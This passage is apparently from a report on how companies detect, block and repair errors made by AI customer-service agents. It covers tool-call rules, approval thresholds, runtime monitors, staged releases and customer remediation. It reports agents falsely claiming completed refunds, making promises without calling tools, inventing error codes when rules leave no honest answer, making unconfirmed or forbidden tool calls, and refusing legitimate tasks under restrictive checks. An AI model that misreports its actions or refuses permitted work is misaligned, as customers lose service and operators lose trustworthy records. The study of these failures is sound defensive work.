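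Higher satisfaction and self-service rates don't show that the agents made fewer errors, because a wrong answer that pleases the customer, like the 60-day refund, can raise both. The failure rates the judges report are more direct evidence of errors, but they cover only failures that somebody wrote a criterion for.

The referral-programme study is a more useful comparison because people checked live conversations for errors. Its new agent raised the share of conversations closed without a human from 63.3% to 80.8%. Reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations, compared with 25.9% for the older scripted bot. In a separate review of 722 conversation segments, 0.7% contained a critical error, below the company's limit of 5%. Gupta and colleagues report no such figures for Nubank's agents.

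## Which errors can be stopped before they take effect?

A short rule in the refund tool would have stopped all 2,200 of the retailer's wrong refunds. With the rule, the tool would compare the purchase date with today's date before paying. The customer bought the coat 45 days ago and the limit is 30, so the tool would pay nothing and send the agent a rejection instead of a refund number.

A company can intervene at four points:

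| Point | Typical check | Effect on the refund fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before a tool call runs | A rule compares the request with company records | Blocks the refund |
| Before a reply goes out | Software compares the reply with the retrieved text and the tool log | None, since the help page supports the 60 days |
| During the conversation | A monitor looks for unusual behaviour, such as repeated calls | None, since every step looks ordinary |
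| Before a new version reaches all customers | Test conversations, then release to a small share of customers | Catches the fault only if edits to help pages go through the same process |

### Rules on tool calls

The retailer might apply these rules to its agent's requests:

| Rule | What it blocks | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer bought the item at most 30 days ago | The coat refund | A refund for the wrong item in a recent order |
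| The contact address matches the account record | A reset link to a stranger, the check that was missing at Meta | An intruder who has already changed the address on file |
| One refund per item and three per customer a month | Double payments and repeated claims | 2,200 customers with one wrong refund each |
| An employee approves refunds above a set amount | Expensive mistakes | Any number of $80 mistakes |

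Like human reviewers, the software has to take its limits from the policy that managers approved, not from the help page. It also has to take its facts from company records. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes a simulated airline customer who lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents handled this customer correctly in all 16 attempts when a rule checked the booking, and in at most one of 16 without the rule.

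The airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, whether or not the policy allowed it. In 78% of the failures with GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error. Four rules that checked the database before each change raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave nearly the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

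One rule, which covered cancellations, produced almost all of the benefit. It blocked 161 tool calls, all of them wrong. A rule about baggage blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them were correct. In a simulated shop whose tools already enforced the policy, extra rules brought no gain, and a bug in one of them blocked requests that the agent had corrected. It therefore seems best to build the 30-day limit into the refund tool and to check a sample of what each rule blocks.

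Rules can also enforce the order of steps. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent had to open a ticket and offer two alternatives before paying a refund. With written instructions alone, three versions of the agent paid too early in 5, 9 and 18 of 30 trials. With a rule on the refund tool, none did. But in 6 of the 20 trials where the rule blocked a refund, the agent never completed the refund properly.

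Telling the agent why a call failed helps. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five models on simulated retail, airline and telecom tasks. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without rules, 68.9% with rules when refusals gave no explanation, and 70.9% when refusals included the broken rule and a hint. The difference between 70.9% and 72.7% could be due to chance.

The rules stopped 1,702 calls, including 338 changes the customer hadn't confirmed and 268 calls on orders or accounts that belonged to someone else. This count overstates the harm avoided, because agents often repeated a blocked call and many of the calls would have failed anyway. In the 1,390 conversations without rules, Sankar and colleagues found at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data.

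A company also has to decide what happens if the check breaks down. Reddy's software let the call through, while Sankar's blocked it. For refunds, the retailer could send the request to an employee.

Some wrong calls break no rule. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested a similar system and found that 42 of 101 wrong calls were of this kind, because the checks covered the airline's policy but not what the customer wanted. For example, if a customer returns a scarf and the agent refunds the gloves from the same recent order, every rule in the retailer's table allows the refund.

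That system combined code with a model that answered questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer had asked for the change. In one trial of 50 airline tasks, the success rate rose from 50% to 68% with the code alone and to 72% with both the code and the model. The difference between 68% and 72% is only two tasks, so the model's contribution is uncertain. Making the agent reconsider every change, without checking anything, did not improve results.

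### When should a person approve an action?

An approval threshold should depend on what a review costs and how much it saves. Suppose an employee takes three minutes to review a refund, which costs the retailer $1.50. If 1% of refunds are wrong and the employee catches half of those, a review saves 0.5% of the refund's value on average, so it saves more than it costs only for refunds above $300.

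During the refund fault, one refund in nine is wrong, and reviewing a refund is worth the cost if it is for about $27 or more. But the approval threshold is still $300, so every $80 refund goes through without review. A threshold based on normal error rates limits the size of single mistakes but does little against a new fault that produces many small ones. The retailer could also send a random sample of refunds below the threshold for approval.

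Errors that build on each other justify more review than this calculation suggests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a simple cost model. In that model, when the expected harm from an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, people should still review about a fifth of actions. When the expected harm is 80% of the cost, they should review almost everything. The exact shares depend on how fast errors are assumed to spread.

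Reviewers also get tired. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness, because people who see many requests begin to approve them without reading them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 50 reviews and whose reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review. When the system sent all 125 test actions for approval, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 72% of the actions, 22% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed this rate of decline and tested the actions of coding agents, so a contact centre can't use these figures to work out how many requests its staff can handle.

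Some evidence comes from real use, though again from outside customer service. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle computer files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not its effect. An approval request at the retailer should therefore show "bought 45 days ago, limit 30 days" and not just "refund order 48213".

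### What if the agent only promises a refund?

If an agent writes "I've refunded your $80" without calling the refund tool, a rule on tool calls can't stop the message because there is no call to block. In the simulated airline and retail conversations studied in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, 45% to 48% of failures ended with the agent falsely claiming success. The figure was 3% in telecom, where the customer could check the result on their own device.

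Software can compare such claims with the tool log before the reply goes out:

1. It finds each completed action or promise in the draft, such as "I've refunded your $80".
2. It looks up which tool would have to perform that action.
3. It searches the log for a successful call to that tool, with the same order and amount.
4. If there is none, it holds the reply, and the agent makes the call or corrects the text.

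Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, built a checker of this kind for promises about the future, such as "someone will call you back". They sent 293 requests to agents with different tools. Without any tools, four small open-weight models made an impossible promise or a false claim in 45.9% of responses, and the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%. Every model sometimes made a promise it had the tool to keep, but didn't call the tool.

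Telling the small models what they couldn't do cut these failures nearly in half when the models had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduling tool and failed to use it. Instructing them to call the tool or decline removed most failures, but made them refuse many requests they could have handled. Rewriting the replies the checker flagged removed more failures with fewer needless refusals. Tang and colleagues' checker confirms only that the agent called the right kind of tool, so it would not have caught a promise of $80 followed by a refund of $8.

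Software can check figures and policy claims by looking for each amount, date and condition in the tool results and retrieved passages, and hold the reply if one is missing. This would probably have stopped Cursor's invented one-device rule, since no company document could have supported it. It would not have stopped the retailer's 60-day promise, because that figure was on the help page. To catch that error, the retailer could keep a short list of approved facts, such as the return period and delivery charges, and compare replies with the list instead.

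A busy contact centre would have to hold many replies. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), AI judges found unsupported facts in 6.33% of agents' messages in simulated business tasks, and in 4.19% of messages in online-bank support. If the retailer's agent sends five messages per conversation, a rate of 4.19% would mean about 2,100 messages with unsupported facts a day. Better training can reduce this number. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, human assessors found unsupported claims in 5.0% of live answers from an agent trained to copy example tool calls and answers, and in 0.6% of those from a version whose training penalised such claims.

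*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a live customer-service system that checks on every turn whether it has enough evidence to answer. When it finds nothing that covers the question, it records a gap so staff can improve the search or write the missing help page.

### How much delay do checks add?

A rule that compares two dates takes a few milliseconds at most, while a check that needs another call to a language model can take seconds. In *EvidenT* (2026), a company assistant that first extracted supporting passages and then wrote its answer from them took about 12 seconds per question instead of 10. Few people would notice the extra two seconds in an email or chat.

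Checking a voice agent's replies before the caller hears them can stop some errors, but it adds to delays that are already long. People usually leave gaps of about 0.2 seconds between turns, according to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026). *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) measured median delays of 2.4 to 3.1 seconds for three systems in November 2026. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, counts a reply as late after 2.75 seconds, or after 4 seconds if the agent has to call a tool. Two more seconds of checking would make the typical reply of all three systems late by either standard.

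If a voice agent starts speaking before the model has finished writing the reply, a check on the whole reply comes too late to stop the opening words. It seems sensible to run quick rules on every call and save slower checks for replies that mention money, deadlines or completed actions. The agent can say "Let me check that for you" while a slower check runs.

Speech also makes confirmations less reliable. In the Spanish calls, which were negotiations over freight rates, callers sometimes said "ok" while the agent was still talking, just to show they were listening. Two of the systems recorded this as agreement to a deal, one in 3 of 15 calls and the other in 2 of 15. A rule requiring the customer's consent would have allowed those deals. The agent should read back the amount and wait for a clear answer before it acts.

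### Can software spot a failing conversation as it happens?

Some problems develop over several steps, as when an agent keeps repeating a search or drifts away from the request. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested a monitor for such problems on 2,823 agent runs. It works as follows:

1. After each step, software describes the step in 43 to 60 numbers. They represent the content of the text, the model's uncertainty about its own wording, and details of the action, such as the tool, the time taken and any error.
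2. A small program predicts the numbers for the next step. It has learned only from healthy runs, so nobody needs to collect and label failures.
3. The monitor adds up large prediction errors from step to step, using the same CUSUM method as the retailer's refund chart.
4. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, which Dubey set using other healthy runs.

The whole process takes less than a millisecond per step. Across the sets of runs, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops, but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. The retailer's fault resembles those cases, since the agent behaved normally and only the text was bad.

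Simple checks did better than the monitor where the right answer could be calculated. One added up the figures the agent had received and compared the sum with the total it reported, and another checked whether the agent had made every required tool call. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 healthy runs (17%). At the retailer, that rate would mean about 1,700 false alarms a day. Dubey then applied the checks unchanged to 120 new runs, where they caught 93% of failures and flagged none of 64 healthy runs.

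Another check tested whether each tool result had a form the tool could normally return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of runs with deliberately corrupted content. It could catch the message "warehouse service unavailable" before the agent misreported it as a warehouse closure.

The simple checks also triggered repairs. The software returned a failed run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, told the agent which check had failed, and let it continue. This rescued 45% of 55 failed runs. Restarting from the same point without a message rescued 16%, so chance explains some of the gain but not most of it. Overall task success rose from 52% to 73%. The repairs used about one extra model call per run and broke no correct run. Giving the agent details of the error, often including the correct total, rescued 36%, no better than just naming the failed check.

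The study does not show how well the monitor detects fabricated results. Dubey had decided in advance that testing this required at least ten fabrications, and 55 runs produced two. In a separate set of runs designed to provoke fabrications, the simple checks caught all 26, but that set had too few healthy runs to test the monitor.

The monitor also needs retraining for each deployment. When trained on one model and used with another, it did barely better than chance. It can't detect a wrong but plausible value, such as 60 days instead of 30. The agents mostly used small models and worked on research and calculation tasks, so the results may differ in customer service. Returning to an earlier step can't reverse a refund that the agent has already paid, so a contact centre would have to run the checks before the agent first moves money.

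### Test customers on the live system

A company can also look for faults by sending its agent requests from invented customers. The retailer sets up a test account with a 45-day-old order, and every hour a program requests a refund that the approved policy requires the agent to refuse. The first test after the 08:50 edit to the help page would have ended in a refund and raised an alarm. By then the agent would have mistakenly refunded about two real customers, for around $160 in total.

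Laskar and colleagues avoided live tools in their tests because they risked changing real customer data. The retailer therefore needs a separate test account, a payment method that moves no real money, and a label that keeps the tests out of its business figures. The tests have to use the same help pages, instructions and model as the live agent, or they may pass while the live agent fails.

One successful test is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because it can handle the same request differently each time. In Reddy's airline tests without rules, the agent succeeded in 29.6% of single attempts but completed only 8% of tasks correctly in all five attempts. If an agent wrongly pays in one attempt out of five, a single test misses the fault 80% of the time, and a series of ten tests misses it about 11% of the time. The tests should also include cases close to the limit, such as purchases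 29, 30 and 31 days old.

Companies can use the same conversations to decide whether to release a new version. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), 36 of 38 automated evaluations approved the version, and two rejected it because too few answers came with evidence. No approved version failed a later evaluation, but the later evaluations used the same criteria and would have missed the same faults.

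### Staged release and automatic shut-off

In a staged release, often called a canary release, a company gives a new version to a few customers and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Nubank starts with 1% to 5% of traffic and watches satisfaction, self-service, handoffs and errors. The assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* first processed past requests while customers still received the old system's answers. It then served a small share of traffic, and the company could immediately switch back to the old system if needed. After that, the company expanded it by region and language.

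*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) recommends trying a version on part of the live traffic, for example about 10%, because it can pass every prepared test and still fail on unusual real cases.

Suppose the retailer had released its edited help page to 1% of conversations. The fault would have produced one wrong refund every two days and cost about $280 in a week, compared with $28,000 under a full release. But it would have been harder to detect from refund totals, because the 1% group would normally have four refunds a day and the fault would raise that to 4.5, too small a change to distinguish from chance within a week. Somebody would therefore have to read the conversations. Reviewers who read all 100 each day would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one wrong refund within a week.

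*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that when an agent can change records, a new version should at first either propose actions without carrying them out or act only after approval. It also recommends deciding in advance which result will stop the release and who has the authority to stop it.

An automatic shut-off works without waiting for that person. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists possible triggers, including a jump in rule violations, a data-leak alert and an abnormal pattern of tool calls. The retailer could have the refund tool switch itself off after 500 refunds in a day. This would stop an agent that pays refunds in an endless loop, but the fault raises the daily total only to about 450, so refunds would reach the limit on roughly one day in 20. During the rush after Christmas, they would reach it every day.

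A narrower trigger works better. If the refund tool switches off after three refunds for purchases more than 30 days old, the fault costs $240. The agent can keep answering questions while employees handle refunds. Evidence on how often such shut-offs catch real faults in customer service is hard to find.

### What does it cost to block a correct action?

Every check sometimes blocks an action that was right. Blocking is worthwhile if the check's precision, the share of blocked actions that are really wrong, is higher than this break-even level:

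break-even precision = cost of a wrong block / (cost of a wrong block + cost of a missed error)

| Action | Cost of a wrong block | Cost of a missed error | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 refund, blocked requests go to an employee | $5 | $80 | 6% |
| $80 refund, the agent refuses and some customers leave for good | $60 | $80 | 43% |
| Password reset, blocked requests go to an employee | $5 | $2,000 | 0.2% |

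The dollar costs are invented, but they show that the best rule depends on what happens after a block. Even a rule that is usually wrong can be worth having if an employee takes over quickly, but it can do more harm than good if the agent just refuses. Wrong refusals are also easier to overlook because they don't appear in refund totals.

A system can look safe because it blocks almost everything. In another of Sankar's tests, the agents could read records but not change them. The success rate of attacks through direct instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents also completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%. An operator should therefore report both the attack success rate and the task completion rate. The restriction was less effective against attacks whose harm lay in the reply, which succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel conversations, compared with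 41.0% without it.

Checks that block handoffs to a person need particular care. *Think Before You Act* includes a check, designed for telecom support, that stops agents from giving up too early. In telecom, the full system improved the results of all eight models tested, but the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. For the airline, the researchers switched the check off because it flagged 26% of handoffs in conversations that had otherwise gone well. In California, a check that keeps customers from reaching a person could soon put a large company in breach of AB 1609.

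Blocking an action can also cause a new error. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from JPMorgan Chase, found that agents sometimes invent explanations, such as error codes, when their rules leave them no honest answer. An agent is in that position if it can't pay a refund, discuss the reason or transfer the customer. When the refund tool rejects a request, it should therefore return a true sentence that the agent may pass on, such as "This purchase is outside our 30-day return period", and the agent should always be able to offer a transfer to a human.

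## What should happen after an error is detected?

Suppose the retailer charts its refunds, and the chart raises an alarm at the end of the fourth day, after 200 wrong refunds. The hours that follow might go like this:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 00:05 | The alarm reaches the night supervisor's phone |
| 00:10 | The supervisor opens the traces of 40 recent refunds and finds four for purchases more than 30 days old |
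| 00:30 | A search of all refunds finds 200 such cases since the morning of 3 March and hardly any before |
| 00:35 | The supervisor switches off the refund tool, so employees handle refund requests |
| 01:00 | The traces lead to version 18 of the returns page |
| 09:00 | The web team restores the 30-day rule, and the supervisor informs managers, customer-service staff and the agent's vendor |

An alarm needs a named recipient. If this one had gone to a shared mailbox that nobody read for two days, the retailer would have lost another $8,000.

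### One bad conversation or a pattern?

During the fault, one refund in nine was wrong, so a sample of 40 had a 99% chance of including at least one wrong refund. A sample of ten would have had a 69% chance. The search at 00:30 was more informative because it showed how many cases there were and when they began.

A single report is harder to interpret. Suppose the first sign of an error is that an employee notices one refund for a 45-day-old coat. The supervisor can search for similar refunds and replay the conversation 20 times with the refund tool disconnected. If the agent repeats the mistake almost every time, the cause is probably something it read, and other conversations are likely to contain the same text. If it never repeats the mistake, its error rate in such conversations could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The supervisor should therefore keep the report on file so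 that somebody can compare it with any later ones.

A feature that all the errors share isn't necessarily their cause. All 200 wrong refunds followed version 18 of the page, but so did the 1,600 correct refunds in those four days. The supervisor has to compare the page with the approved policy.

### Who may switch the agent off?

The person on duty should be able to stop a tool without asking permission, while a manager decides when to restart it. The retailer lost about $70 in further wrong refunds during the 25 minutes of checking, which was reasonable. If the alarm had concerned password resets, where one error can give a stranger control of an account, the supervisor should have switched off the tool before investigating.

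The supervisor had four options:

| Action | Effect on the fault | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the agent's previous version | None, if help pages are not part of the version | Loses recent improvements |
| Restore the old help page | Ends the fault once the search software uses the old text | Low, but the supervisor must know the cause |
| Switch off the refund tool | Stops the refunds, though the agent still tells customers about the 60 days | Employees handle about 450 refunds a day |
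| Switch off the agent | Stops the refunds and the false statements | Employees handle 10,000 conversations a day |

For a large company with customers in California, the last option would also make AB 1609's 15-minute handoff limit hard to meet.

The team must save the evidence before repairing anything. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends revoking a compromised agent's credentials and preserving its logs, memory and retrieved texts. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating faulty material and recording where it spread before deleting it. It also advises checking whether copies could bring the fault back. At the retailer, the 60-day rule might remain in a reply template or in the agent's notes about a customer.

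### Finding everyone affected

Switching off the tool does nothing for customers who have already received a wrong refund or a false answer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a rollback as a return to an earlier point, with compensating actions for steps that have already taken effect. To choose those actions, the retailer searches its traces for every conversation in which the agent retrieved version 18. In this example, it finds 3,000:

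| Group | How the retailer identifies it | Conversations | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund after day 30 | Compares purchase and refund dates | 200 | Let the customers keep the money |
| Customer heard about the 60 days but got no refund | Searches the agent's replies | 700 | Send a correction |
| Neither | Everything else | 2,100 | None |

The retailer could try to reclaim the $16,000, but the customers did nothing wrong, and the lost goodwill might outweigh the money recovered. Some of the 200 refunds may be correct, because the law can entitle a customer to a refund for a faulty item after the shop's own return period has ended.

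Some of the 700 may have put off a return because of the agent's answer. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's wrong answer, so it seems safest to honour the 60 days for anything these customers bought before they received the correction. The search also misses people who read the page on the website themselves, and the retailer can reach them only by posting a notice.

The opposite fault would hurt customers more. Suppose version 18 had shortened the return period from 30 days to 14, and the agent had refused 50 valid refund requests a day for 44 days. The retailer should then contact all 2,200 customers and accept their returns, even if the 30 days have since passed.

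*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, tells businesses to correct problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. It gives the example of an agent that sometimes ignores a company's extended returns policy. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the people affected.

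If traces don't record which version of a page the agent read, the retailer cannot find the wrongly refused customers with a search. A trace might show only that the agent read "Returns" and refused to refund a coat bought 20 days earlier. The agent may have applied the 14-day limit or refused because the coat was worn. The live page shows 30 days again, so checking it would not reveal the reason.

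The date of the edit may not show which version of the page the agent used either. If the search software kept using the old page for some hours, or the retailer released the edit to only some customers, both versions were in use at the same time. Employees would then have to read every refusal, and they would still have to guess at the causes of some. If the agent also refused 100 refunds a day for good reasons, they would have 6,600 conversations to read, which would take almost 1,300 hours at the pace of Nashville's 911 reviewers.

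### Employees as detectors

Suppose ten of the 50 wrongly refused customers contact the retailer again each day and reach a person. If 100 employees are on duty, most see no such case and the others correct one or two, so nobody sees a pattern. If the employees who correct these cases record "agent refused a valid refund" and the conversation number in one shared list, ten entries appear there each day.

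Repeat contacts and complaints should go in the same list. The CMA wants someone with appropriate experience to review complaints and feedback regularly. The employee who takes over from the AI agent should record the reason for the handoff, because an agent that has misunderstood the policy can't report that it has.

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which 40 support employees gave feedback on AI-drafted replies during their normal work. They chose between two drafts, rated the documents the drafts were based on and flagged missing information. Each employee did this for about 11 cases a day, with more than 5,000 cases covered in total, and they remained as productive as colleagues who didn't take part. The time needed to update the models fell from three months to weeks.

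When employees reported missing information during the conversation, checks by people and a language model agreed with 76.5% of the reports, compared with 63.9% when employees reported it afterwards. Timing made a negligible difference for other kinds of feedback. A contact centre could therefore ask employees during the conversation what the agent did not know, and leave other questions until the customer has gone.

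At Airbnb, an employee saw every draft before the customer did, but when an AI agent answers customers directly, employees see only the conversations that reach them.

### Evidence in the handoff screen

*Evidence-in-the-Loop*, published in July 2026, describes a financial platform that collects such feedback when its agent hands a conversation to a person. The employee's screen shows the customer's question, the agent's attempted answer, up to 50 help articles that the search found, and any business rules that applied. The employee marks what went wrong, and each diagnosis leads to a different repair:

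| What the employee finds | Repair |
|---|---|
| The right article was in the list but ranked too low | A training example for the ranking program, with the right article and seven wrong ones |
| A business rule was misleading | A change to the rule's conditions |
| The evidence was good, but the agent chose badly | A training example that pairs the right choice with the wrong one |
| No article covered the question | Better search or a new article |

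The traces go into review queues and sets of past conversations, which the developers replay to test each proposed repair. The traces never change the live agent automatically. *AIR* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the agent contains an incident and then derives a new rule to block similar actions. The slower method seems safer for a contact centre, since a badly written rule could make the agent refuse thousands of customers.

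The financial platform's developers also used past conversations to find the agent's main weakness, which was how it ranked search results. For 309 test questions, the search included the right article in its top 50 about 97% of the time, but the ranking program put it first only 56% of the time. Replacing one language model with another changed the final accuracy by less than one percentage point. The developers therefore retrained the ranking program, and later the model that makes the final choice. On 200 conversations set aside for testing, the share without any mistake rose from 86.5% to 92.5%, a gain of 12 conversations.

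After launch, reviewers checked 1,508 conversations handled by the new agent and the same number handled by an older system that only searched for articles and wrote answers. They judged 89.52% of the new agent's conversations correct and 79.00% of the older system's. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but customers reached the two systems by different routes and may have asked different questions.

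The result is also weak evidence about the handoff screen itself, because the new agent differed from the old system in many other ways and the study doesn't report how many annotations employees made or how much those annotations improved the agent. The screen also can't reveal errors, such as the retailer's 60-day refunds, in conversations that the agent never hands off.

### How does an error become a permanent test?

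The retailer can turn the coat refund into a regression test in four steps:

1. An engineer copies the trace and replaces the customer's details with invented ones.
2. The engineer fixes the date in the test, so the coat is always 45 days old.
3. A manager writes down the correct outcome under the approved policy: no refund, a true explanation and the offer of a transfer.
4. Software runs the test before every change to the model, the instructions or the help pages.

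The test needs to use the help page that is about to go live, because a test that uses a stored copy of the correct page will still pass after another editor makes the same mistake. Stored copies are useful for measuring the effect of a change to the agent's instructions. The developers in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* replayed 200 conversations with the same articles each time and changed only the instructions. The share of conversations without mistakes rose from 79.0% to 83.5%, and they could attribute the gain to the new wording.

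*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends a collection of 50 to 200 such tests, few enough to run after every change. Rerunning them matters because a repair for one error can cause others. In one of Commey's experiments, adding general rules to a small model's prompt reduced the number of document-based answers that passed from 26 out of 30 to 9.

Gupta and colleagues are less cautious and write that changing one step of a routine doesn't require re-testing the whole prompt. Nubank's repairs are narrower than the rules Commey added, and its models are stronger, so skipping the full re-test is probably less risky for Nubank. But 200 tests take few resources to run, so it seems sensible to run them all.

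Regression tests block repeats of known faults but do not predict new ones. In Wu's audit, they blocked 87% of repeats but fully caught none of the original incidents. The coat test will not detect the error if the next editor gets the delivery charges wrong. The tests also need maintenance. If the retailer deliberately extends its return period to 60 days, the coat test will fail until somebody changes the expected outcome.

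### Why do people act late on a signal?

A company that uses an agent may assume that its vendor is watching for errors, while the vendor waits for instructions. Under British consumer law, the company is responsible for what the agent does even if someone else built it or runs it. In *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI*, the British law firm Knights therefore advises companies to secure contractual rights to audit their suppliers and remedy problems.

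Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published guidance on AI in October 2026. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports that the regulator sees a risk of firms depending too heavily on these providers. This warning doesn't measure how much time companies lose, but a company can reduce the risk by keeping control of one way to stop the agent. If a retailer controls access to its payment system, its night supervisor can cut off the agent's refunds without calling the vendor.

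A manager who sees good automated scores may dismiss a complaint as an exception. The coffee-ordering agent's release gate missed all 23 defects in one batch, so it would have given false reassurance. At Nubank, one judge model gave every test conversation the same verdict until the team improved the judge's instructions. Until then, its scores would not have shown whether the agent was getting better or worse.

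A manager with a containment target has a reason to wait for more evidence before switching off the refund tool, because switching it off sends about 450 more conversations a day to employees and lowers the retailer's containment rate by up to 4.5 percentage points. The trade-off between self-service and satisfaction at Nubank creates a similar incentive, but Gupta and colleagues don't report how often it delays a shutdown. The retailer could remove the incentive by excluding handoffs during an investigation from the manager's target.

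### What should an operator report?

In July 2026, the FCA published a review of how financial firms monitor whether customers get good outcomes. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026), smaller firms may use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and address harm to customers. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a summary of the October guidance by the law firm Latham & Watkins, predicts closer supervision of firms' use of AI and advises firms to have evidence ready.

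Four measures would cover an operator's response to errors:

| Measure | Calculation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from the first occurrence to recognition | Leaves out faults that nobody has found |
| Share found internally | Errors found by the company's own checks or staff, divided by all known errors | Rises if the company makes it harder to complain |
| Time to containment | Time from recognition until the error stops | Looks shorter if managers are slow to acknowledge the error |
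| Share of affected customers corrected | Customers who received a remedy, divided by all affected customers | Depends on how many affected customers the company finds |

With the refund chart, the retailer's detection delay falls from 43 days to less than four, and its time to containment falls from one day to five minutes. *SoK* recommends regular exercises with simulated incidents to reduce the time to containment. The retailer could use an exercise to check whether the night supervisor knows where the switch is.

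To calculate the detection delay, the company must search old traces for the first occurrence of the error. If it deletes traces after 30 days, it may underestimate delays longer than that. It should report both the median and the longest delay, because one fault that lasts for weeks can do more harm than many that last an hour.

A company that misses many affected customers can report a higher correction rate than one that finds them all. Suppose two companies each wrongly refuse 2,200 refunds. One finds 500 of the customers and repays them all, so it reports 100%. The other finds all 2,200 and repays 1,980, so it reports 90%, although it helped almost four times as many people. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends checking a clean-up against the original inventory of what the fault affected, not a new list. A company should therefore publish the number of affected customers alongside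 the percentage and explain how it found them.
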